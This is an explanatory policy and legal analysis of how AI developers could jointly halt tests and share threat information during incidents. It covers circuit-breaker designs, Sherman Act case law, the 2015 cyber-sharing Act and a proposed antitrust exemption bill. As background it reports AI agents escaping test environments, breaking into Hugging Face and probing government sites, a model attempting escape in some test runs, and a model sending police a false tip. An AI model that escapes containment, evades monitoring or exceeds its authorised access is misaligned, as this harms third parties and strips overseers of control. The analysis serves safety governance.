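Around the same time, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. The two companies' training pauses probably overlapped, but there is no public sign that they agreed on them. The public learned of OpenAI's training pause in mid-August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and of Anthropic's about two weeks later, so a third developer that wanted to pause at the same time would have had to hear about the pauses privately.

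OpenAI's second pause came after an agent in training escaped its restricted environment on 20 September through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, wrote that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes but that the training run went on for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's rule was that staff should stop a run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

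The wider pause came six days after the escape. On 26 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A spokesperson told *Scoop* that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident" that it had better safeguards and alignment (Mills, 2026). On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

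OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks. But it alone decided when to stop and when it was confident enough to restart. A competitor could not have known in advance when the pause would begin or how long it would last.

### What a circuit breaker for AI would need

A joint halt by AI companies would need a public measure to trigger it, someone to declare it, a defined activity to stop and a rule for restarting. The companies have good candidates for the activity but weak ones for the other three.

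Several proposals offer a measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes blocking training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a limit on training runs would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were taking a test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a Capability Surge Index, based on ideas from bank regulation, to track how quickly the leading labs' models are improving. The index might justify a slowdown over months, but it would not register a break-in on a Saturday morning.

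*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes the closest equivalent to a market circuit breaker. It describes a controlled environment in which many AI agents trade with each other. The system would monitor for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. It could then limit how fast certain agents may act, much as price bands slow trading in a single stock, or in serious cases pause all non-essential activity. Someone would have to see all the agents' transactions for this to work, but in early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about their own agents' message board.

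The number of incidents a company counts would depend on how hard it looks for them. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most of which had caused no known harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not finish the task any other way. If such cases counted towards a threshold for halting, the company that tested most thoroughly would trigger the halt.

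A better trigger might be a single serious event, such as an agent from a company's test gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The victim could confirm the event, so the trigger would not depend on the developer alone. But in July, the two companies took a week after the intrusion ended to work out whose agents were responsible. A halt that waited for proof would have started too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could still have stopped similar tests elsewhere.

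Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that banks did this with fixed thresholds. An AI company could do it more easily, because it could classify a doubtful case as minor. It could also rush to finish a training run before an expected halt, which would be AI's version of the magnet effect.

It is unclear who would declare the halt. The source company usually has the best evidence and the most to lose. A government agency would be more neutral, and federal agencies already accept voluntary reports, but none has clear authority to halt tests across the industry. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. That would help ensure that companies can stop their models, but they would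 still need to know who can tell them to do so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes". For now, a neutral body that the companies appoint may be more realistic than a regulator, but it would lack the SEC's legal protection.

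The activity to halt is easier to define, because OpenAI has already defined one. Its July rule covered frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. A joint halt could be narrower, covering only hacking tests that use a particular benchmark, testing firm or piece of software. This would delay research but leave customers' services running. Stopping those services would be much more harmful, because hospitals, businesses and incident responders may depend on them.

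Competitors would also have to trust each other to stop. Unlike trading on an exchange, tests at an AI company are hard for outsiders to see, and a company that secretly continued would gain time on its rivals. Outside evaluators could check whether testing had stopped, provided the companies had given them access to their systems before the incident.

The restart rule is the least developed part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying what would trigger a pause or how it would work. *Distributional AGI Safety* would let agents resume once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is sensible, but an investigation can take weeks, and companies may refuse to join a halt with no end date. A fixed period avoids that problem. In a different setting,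 Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

A joint halt could combine the two. It would end after, say, three days unless the source company reported that the danger was continuing, and each company would check its own systems before restarting. The check matters more than the exact length of the halt, because when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, it had fixed only the flaw it knew about, and the agents got out through another one.

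## What antitrust law allows during an incident

An engineer who discovers an attack may have to consult a lawyer before calling a competitor. In the United States, the lawyer's main concern will be section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. States and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their damages.

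### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 applies only to agreements. If two developers each decide on their own to stop a test, neither has broken the law, even if one stopped because it heard that the other had. But courts can infer an agreement from what companies do. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose certain terms on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had agreed among themselves. An email asking five AI developers to stop testing by noon would be similar enough to that letter to raise concern.

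Once there is an agreement, the court chooses a test. Under the per se rule, it finds the agreement illegal without considering its effects or the reasons for it. Courts reserve this rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much. If that doesn't settle the case, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Defendants often win under this rule, but the litigation can take years.

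Courts applying the rule of reason weigh an agreement's effects on competition, and preventing a disaster is not one of those effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the Act reflects a decision by Congress that competition produces better results, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient about AI, because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

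AI companies would do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition than that competition is dangerous. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if the process for setting them is impartial. Developers that warn each other about an attack can argue that the warning keeps all their products working, so customers still have a choice. Developers that agree to slow down because the race is dangerous are arguing that competition itself is harmful, a defense the Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

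### Protections for sharing cyber threats

Companies in other industries worried about antitrust long before AI developers did. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share threat information with competitors because of legal advice. That April, the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", according to Just Security. They reasoned that technical data about attacks is very different from prices or business plans. The statement still stands, but it only describes how two federal agencies see the law, so a state or a customer could still sue.

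Congress provided firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not break antitrust law when they swap cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. But the Act expressly does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition.

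The Act defines a threat as something that endangers an information system or the data in it. The break-in at Hugging Face easily fits this definition. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon fits it poorly, because nobody is attacking a computer system, and the false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police fits even less well. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so it might not cover some distillation.

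Lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research that frontier developers share, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. Just Security reads the Act as dealing with traditional cybersecurity and not covering current AI risks.

The Act is in force as of early December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. It originally ran until 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap is keeping it in force while banks, utilities and other industries ask for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Business groups hope to add a ten-year renewal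 to the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The Senate is deadlocked because Rand Paul, who chairs its homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

If the Act lapses again, it will still protect companies for what they shared while it was in force. A company that shares an indicator during the lapse would have to rely on the 2014 statement and ordinary antitrust law.

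No court has ruled on any of these acts in an AI incident, but existing law suggests how each would fare:

| Act | Likely test | Main authority | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on an indicator | Exempt if it concerns a cyber threat, otherwise rule of reason | 2015 Act, 2014 statement | Low |
| Naming a suspect customer | Rule of reason | *Cement Manufacturers* (1925) | Fairly low |
| Lending staff or models | Exempt if it concerns a cyber threat, otherwise rule of reason | 2015 Act, research-venture law | Depends on what each side learns |
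| Agreeing to block the same account | Disputed | *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) | Moderate, higher if the customer is a rival |
| Agreeing to halt a test or release | Disputed, possibly per se | *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) | High, especially for a release |

### Passing on an indicator

Even without the 2015 Act, a company could probably send a competitor a host name or a file signature without violating antitrust law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanging price information is not automatically illegal. A host name or file signature contains no information about prices or plans, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that sharing it harmed competition.

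Antitrust law is a little less clear about sharing jailbreaks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that wants a safe harbor for AI safety work, told the agencies that their 2014 statement suits threat signatures and IP addresses but does not adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The agencies' reasoning still seems to apply to jailbreaks, because the text of a jailbreak is also technical and reveals nothing about prices.

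The antitrust risk comes from details the sender adds to a warning. If a developer writes that its next model, due in March, can find such flaws by itself, it has told a competitor when the model will be released and what it can do. The developer can usually leave those details out. For instance, a warning from OpenAI on 5 July would not have needed to name the model.

### Naming a suspect customer

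The best precedent is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers had promised builders enough cement for particular jobs at a set price, and some builders claimed more than the job needed. The makers exchanged details of the contracts to catch these builders, and also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their payments. The Supreme Court found no violation, partly because the makers had not agreed on how to treat the customers on those lists.

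A criminal who opens accounts with four AI companies under false names is in much the same position as the builders. One company could tell the others which account it caught and what the account did, and let each decide how to respond.

The 2015 Act may not protect the exchange, because it does not permit companies to swap customer lists. Congress probably did not have a single account tied to a single attack in mind when it set that limit. A file of the nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic banned for distillation looks more like a customer list, although Anthropic could argue that fraudulent accounts are not customers in any ordinary sense. The sender can reduce the risk by leaving out what each customer paid and how much it used the service, since a competitor could use those details to win business.

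### Lending staff or models

Courts usually apply the rule of reason when competitors jointly produce something none of them could produce alone. The 2015 Act also protects assistance against a cyber threat. If Anthropic had given Hugging Face a model without the usual filters to help it analyse the July attack, the antitrust risk would have been small, because Hugging Face was a victim of the attack and not a rival developer.

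Engineers who help a direct competitor may see its unreleased models, training methods or customer data. The Frontier Model Forum's members already limit how they use the information they share, and a company that lends staff would want similar limits. It could also choose people who don't work on competing products. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but focused on models they had already released. Felstead suspects they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

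A company that lends engineers to a competitor may want a promise that the competitor won't hire them. An agreement between competitors not to hire each other's staff can be a per se violation if it stands alone. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California applied the rule of reason to a similar promise because it was reasonably necessary to a wider collaboration. A promise that covers only the engineers on loan, for a short period, should be defensible.

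The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could help with longer investigations. It requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, not triple. Companies have 90 days after signing an agreement to notify, so they don't have to file anything during the emergency. But they need a written agreement, and Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving AI work. That is probably true for a phone call on the first night, but less true when two companies spend three weeks decoding an attacker's files together. The Act does not protect agreements to limit output.

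### Agreeing to block the same account

If three developers receive the same evidence and each decides on its own to block the account, they have a good defence under *Cement Manufacturers*. An agreement among them to block it is a group boycott, which the 2015 Act does not protect.

The worst precedent for AI developers that jointly cut off a company for distilling their models is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying the designs had been unlawful. The AI developers would also be acting together to punish copying.

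Defendants have fared better in later cases. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. A ransomware gang does not compete with AI developers, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to block one. But a Chinese or American start-up that builds products on frontier models could argue that it can't compete without them, and a court might then be much less lenient with the companies that jointly shut it out.

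In many incidents, an agreement would add little, because each company has its own reasons to block a criminal. An agreement could help more with timing, because a distiller like Alibaba can move its traffic to accounts that are still open, so blocking all its accounts at once would work better. One company could announce when it plans to act and ask for nothing in return. But if the others all act at the same minute, a plaintiff would cite *Interstate Circuit*.

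### Agreeing to halt a test or release

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA for restricting how many football games colleges could televise. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without further inquiry, "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court applied the rule of reason in this case because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have a product at all.

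The legal risk depends partly on what the companies halt. Delaying a release keeps a product from customers, but customers may never notice if the companies stop a hacking test for three days, so the companies would have a fair argument for the rule of reason. They could not count on that argument succeeding, because antitrust law also protects competition in research. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back anti-pollution equipment through what looked like a joint research programme, and the carmakers settled.

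The antitrust risk also depends on how the halt is designed. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. This carries little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself, but companies that all sign a formal agreement risk the per se rule. Felstead finds it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A reliable halt needs firm commitments and a way to check that everyone has stopped, and both would help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

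Lawyers differ on how a court would treat a halt. Just Security warns that companies that coordinate limited releases could commit a per se violation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and one thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

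On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the development of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint cites no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders made the agreement in public, through essays and interviews. Anthropic's chief executive had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Although the case concerns a long slowdown rather than an emergency halt, it shows that companies could be sued even if federal officials approve of their actions.

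An informal request from the White House would not give companies antitrust immunity for agreeing to a halt. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their price-fixing or tacitly approved it. Companies may jointly ask the government to order a halt, because the courts protect lobbying, but no agency has clear authority to order one.

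A shared supplier has more freedom than the competing companies it serves. If a testing firm such as Irregular found a fault in its own test, it could stop running the test for every client. This would not be an agreement among the clients unless they had arranged it through the firm.

### Guidance that could settle the doubts

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies aimed to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Even seven days is too long during an active incident, but companies could submit a response plan before they need it. In 2000, the Justice Department told the energy industry's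 research institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. A business review letter does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on how they would assess collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew them on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. One reason they gave was that the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented from the withdrawal.

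Losing the guidelines may matter less to the largest AI developers than it seems. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed that. Another zone covered joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. That might have helped two developers investigating a flaw together. Neither zone covered per se violations. But the guidelines did give company lawyers a federal document to cite when approving ordinary cooperation.

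The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026. Several organisations, including RAND, the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked them to address AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published anything by early December. Ferguson's position is hard to predict. In September, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, but this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), and guidance would not have to exempt anyone.

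### EU and UK competition law

Companies that operate worldwide must also satisfy European regulators. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same test. The EU also exempts many joint research agreements because it expects partners with complementary skills to produce better or cheaper products (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But the exemption does not cover agreements to limit output, and competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million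 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A joint halt to safety-related research could raise a similar concern. EU cybersecurity law encourages companies to exchange threat indicators but, unlike the US Act, does not exempt these exchanges from competition law.

### Whether antitrust is the real obstacle

Company lawyers seem to block some contact between rivals. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, frequently name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious legal teams would allow hardly any contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. The Frontier Model Forum's director gave Congress a similar account of the talks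 on distillation. All of these accounts come from people who want clearer law, and those who wrote the Just Security article also helped develop the antitrust bill introduced in July 2026. However, the Justice Department and the FTC, which had no such interest, found the same hesitation over cyber threats in 2014.

Companies have still cooperated when they wanted to. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not wait for an exemption. Writing as a lawyer at a large firm, Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies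 have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Existing law probably permits most of what companies need to do in the first hours of an incident, but their lawyers may still say no. If a call between competitors leads to a class action, the lawyer who approved it has made an expensive and visible mistake, whereas few people will ever know if a lawyer blocked a warning that would have prevented a break-in at a competitor.

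OpenAI and Hugging Face talked to each other during the week they lost in July 2026, so antitrust law does not explain the lost time. It might explain why OpenAI apparently did not warn other developers after 5 July, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI suggested such a warning or that a lawyer stopped it.

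## Proposed antitrust protections and the case against them

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill to protect AI developers that work together on security. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks sponsor the Senate version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It is modeled on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, but would also protect agreements to delay or stop work on AI.

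The sponsors were thinking mainly of distillation. Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), begins with Chinese labs that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The proposal also predates the Hugging Face break-in. Bob Latta, who leads the House version with George Whitesides, had offered an earlier draft in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an addition to the annual defense bill.

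### The six covered risks

The bill protects companies only when they are dealing with one of six risks. The examples here are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

| Covered risk | Example that would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state-run lab copies a frontier model through fake accounts |
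| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak gets several models to explain how to make a nerve agent |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | Agents shut down part of a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down | OpenAI's agents escape from a hacking test |
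| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above | A model retrains itself to avoid monitoring |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above, or that benefits one of the four countries | A criminal group steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking |

The bill defines a risk as the "potential" for such harm, so companies would not have to wait for the harm to happen. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server would probably qualify, even though nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. The weapons jailbreak also qualifies, although it fits the 2015 Act poorly.

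The list of covered risks does not include ordinary crime, such as the fraud with fake dating profiles, and the studio's location in China would not make it an arm of the Chinese state. Companies that shared information about the fraud would have to rely on existing law.

Distillation is harder to fit within the bill than the sponsors' summary suggests. Alibaba is a private company, so developers would have to show that the Chinese government controlled or directed it. They could instead use the sixth risk, which treats systematic querying to copy a model as unauthorised access, but they would then have to show that the copying benefited one of the four countries or created a substantial risk of one of the other harms, such as a weapon. A security team with a list of fake accounts may not be able to show either.

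### Sharing information and lending help

Under the bill, two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without violating antitrust law. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The companies would not have to notify anyone first. A victim such as Hugging Face or a testing firm such as Irregular could also use the protection, because it is not limited to AI developers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) adds that companies could work through a coordinating body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

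Companies could not use this protection to fix prices, divide up markets, monopolise, boycott anyone or exchange price or cost information. The 2015 Act also rules out exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition, but the bill does not. Developers could therefore share details of thousands of suspect accounts with less worry about antitrust liability. They could perhaps also tell each other when an unreleased model was due, if this was relevant to a covered risk, and the bill's critics have good reason to dislike that.

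A company that receives information would be protected only if it uses the information for security and "has implemented reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. The bill does not specify which controls are reasonable. Forum members already restrict how they use each other's information, so they may need to change little. A start-up with no controls could receive a warning and have no protection when it acted on it. The sender would keep its protection even if the recipient misused the warning.

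### Agreeing to delay or stop

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before the companies begin the delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need permission, and there would be no waiting period.

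The clause also has no time limit. It would cover both a three-day halt to a hacking test and a two-year slowdown of the whole industry, which explains much of the opposition to exemptions of this kind.

The notice would stay confidential. The Justice Department could use it only in connection with an injunction, so it apparently could not pass the warning to CISA or other developers, and the companies would have to send it separately. The June draft also required notice to the FTC and let it seek an injunction, but the July bill gives both roles to the Justice Department alone.

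### What companies would have to prove

The bill would give companies an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise and prove. A company would have to show that it was more likely than not acting in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill would not prevent anyone from suing, so a company could spend years in litigation even if it won.

The "exclusive" purpose requirement allows other purposes if they account for no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action. Federal tax rules use similar wording to decide whether a charity operates exclusively for charitable purposes, and they set no fixed percentage. Suppose three developers act together against a distiller, protecting both national security and their own revenue. Since the test concerns purpose, the commercial benefit should not defeat the defence by itself. But an email in which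 a sales director asks for the halt to last until the end of the quarter might defeat it, because it would be evidence of a commercial purpose.

Even if a company proves its purpose, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against an agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, jointly suspending the models that hospitals use to defend their networks might leave the hospitals more exposed to attack. Under the June draft, companies lost their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves more of that decision to the courts.

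### An incident at two in the morning

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an engineer at one developer finds that agents have escaped from a hacking test through a flaw in a package server. The agents are also using an account with a competitor. Two other developers run the same test. If the bill were law, the companies' options would look like this:

| Act | When the bill would protect it |
|---|---|
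| Sending host names and a description of the flaw | At once |
| Searching logs and reporting the result to a competitor | At once |
| Lending engineers or a model without the usual filters | At once |
| Deciding alone to block the account or stop a test | No protection needed |
| Agreeing to block the same account | Unclear |
| Agreeing to stop the test | After notice to the Justice Department |
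| Agreeing to delay a release | After notice to the Justice Department |

If the companies had a template and the right address, a lawyer could complete the notice within minutes by filling in the risk and the scope. But the bill does not specify whether an email counts, whether one company can file for all of them, or whether a developer that joins the halt later needs a new notice. The Justice Department could settle these questions by publishing a form.

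The bill requires notice before the companies begin the delay, so companies that agreed at 2:10, gave notice at 2:30 and stopped the tests at 2:40 would probably meet the requirement. But the Supreme Court held in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that an agreement can violate the Sherman Act before anyone acts on it, so a cautious lawyer would still send the notice before the companies agreed.

Agreeing to block the same account is the hardest case. It looks like a boycott, which the bill excludes from the protection for sharing information but not from the protection for joint delays and limits. Refusing to serve one customer arguably limits the "use" of AI, and on that reading the companies could agree to block the account once they had sent a notice. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, because it lists boycotts, without qualification, among the things that stay illegal. It also describes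 the notice as necessary before "any coordinated action", which is broader than the bill's wording. Until a court decides, each company would do better to block the account on its own.

If a customer sued a year later, the companies would have to reconstruct what they did during the incident. They would need the notice and a record of when it was sent, the messages they exchanged, a list of who joined the calls, and evidence that the recipients had controls in place. It would help if no one from sales had been involved. They would also have to explain any early mistakes, such as blaming a foreign government for what turned out to be a harmless fault. The bill's protection depends on the companies' purpose and good faith, so it would probably cover an honest mistake, though not explicitly.

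### The bill in December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), H.R. 9914, has not become law. It went to the Judiciary Committee the day Latta introduced it. FastDemocracy's bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), listed no later action, and there is no public sign of a hearing or vote since.

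The defense bill offered a faster way to get an AI antitrust exemption through Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried this in September, but they do not appear to have succeeded.

This Congress ends in early January. If it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where, as Parekh notes, Democrats will control both houses. Support from both parties should help, but the president could still veto the bill. The bill also relies on the 2015 Act for its definition of "antitrust laws," and that Act will soon expire unless Congress renews it. A court would probably still apply the old definition, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by writing the definition into the new bill.

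### Permission from a state

A state can sometimes protect competitors from federal antitrust law without help from Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that states could use this power to let AI companies coordinate on safety. The power comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales, because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain states.

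When private companies make the decisions, the protection applies only if the state clearly authorises them to restrict competition and actively supervises what they do. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court explained that the supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not be an active participant in the market.

A state therefore cannot simply declare an agreement immune. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity* argues that California made this mistake in AB 1340, which lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively. According to the article, California authorised private competitors to collude and then announced that the exemption applied.

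If companies agreed to a halt at 2 a.m., the state would need an official on call who understood the incident and could reject their plan. Letting the halt take effect unless the official objected by morning would be risky. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court found state supervision inadequate because insurers' rates took effect unless the state objected, and nobody had properly checked them. State permission would therefore be more suitable for the second day of a halt than for the first hour. Another state could also still enforce its own antitrust law.

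### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets competitors cooperate for national defence under government supervision. The president, or an agency acting for the president, must first find a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Federal officials then oversee the meetings at which the companies draft an agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies can defend themselves against antitrust claims if they prove that they stayed within the agreement's terms.

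The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it could plausibly cover an agreement on AI-driven hacking. Once an agreement existed, with detailed plans for particular emergencies, companies could act on it immediately. But drafting one is slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on medical supplies for Covid-19 took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency.

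This would also put the government in charge, which might reassure people who don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. But it would need an administration willing to sponsor the agreement. The White House already runs a group in which developers share information about software flaws, so it might well support a plan for emergency warnings. It seems much less likely to sponsor an industry-wide slowdown.

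### Guidance without a new law

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance without waiting for Congress or a state to act. They could extend their 2014 statement on cyber threats to jailbreaks, runaway agents and poisoned training data, or include AI in their new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. If the technology changed, the agencies could revise the guidance much more easily than Congress could amend a law.

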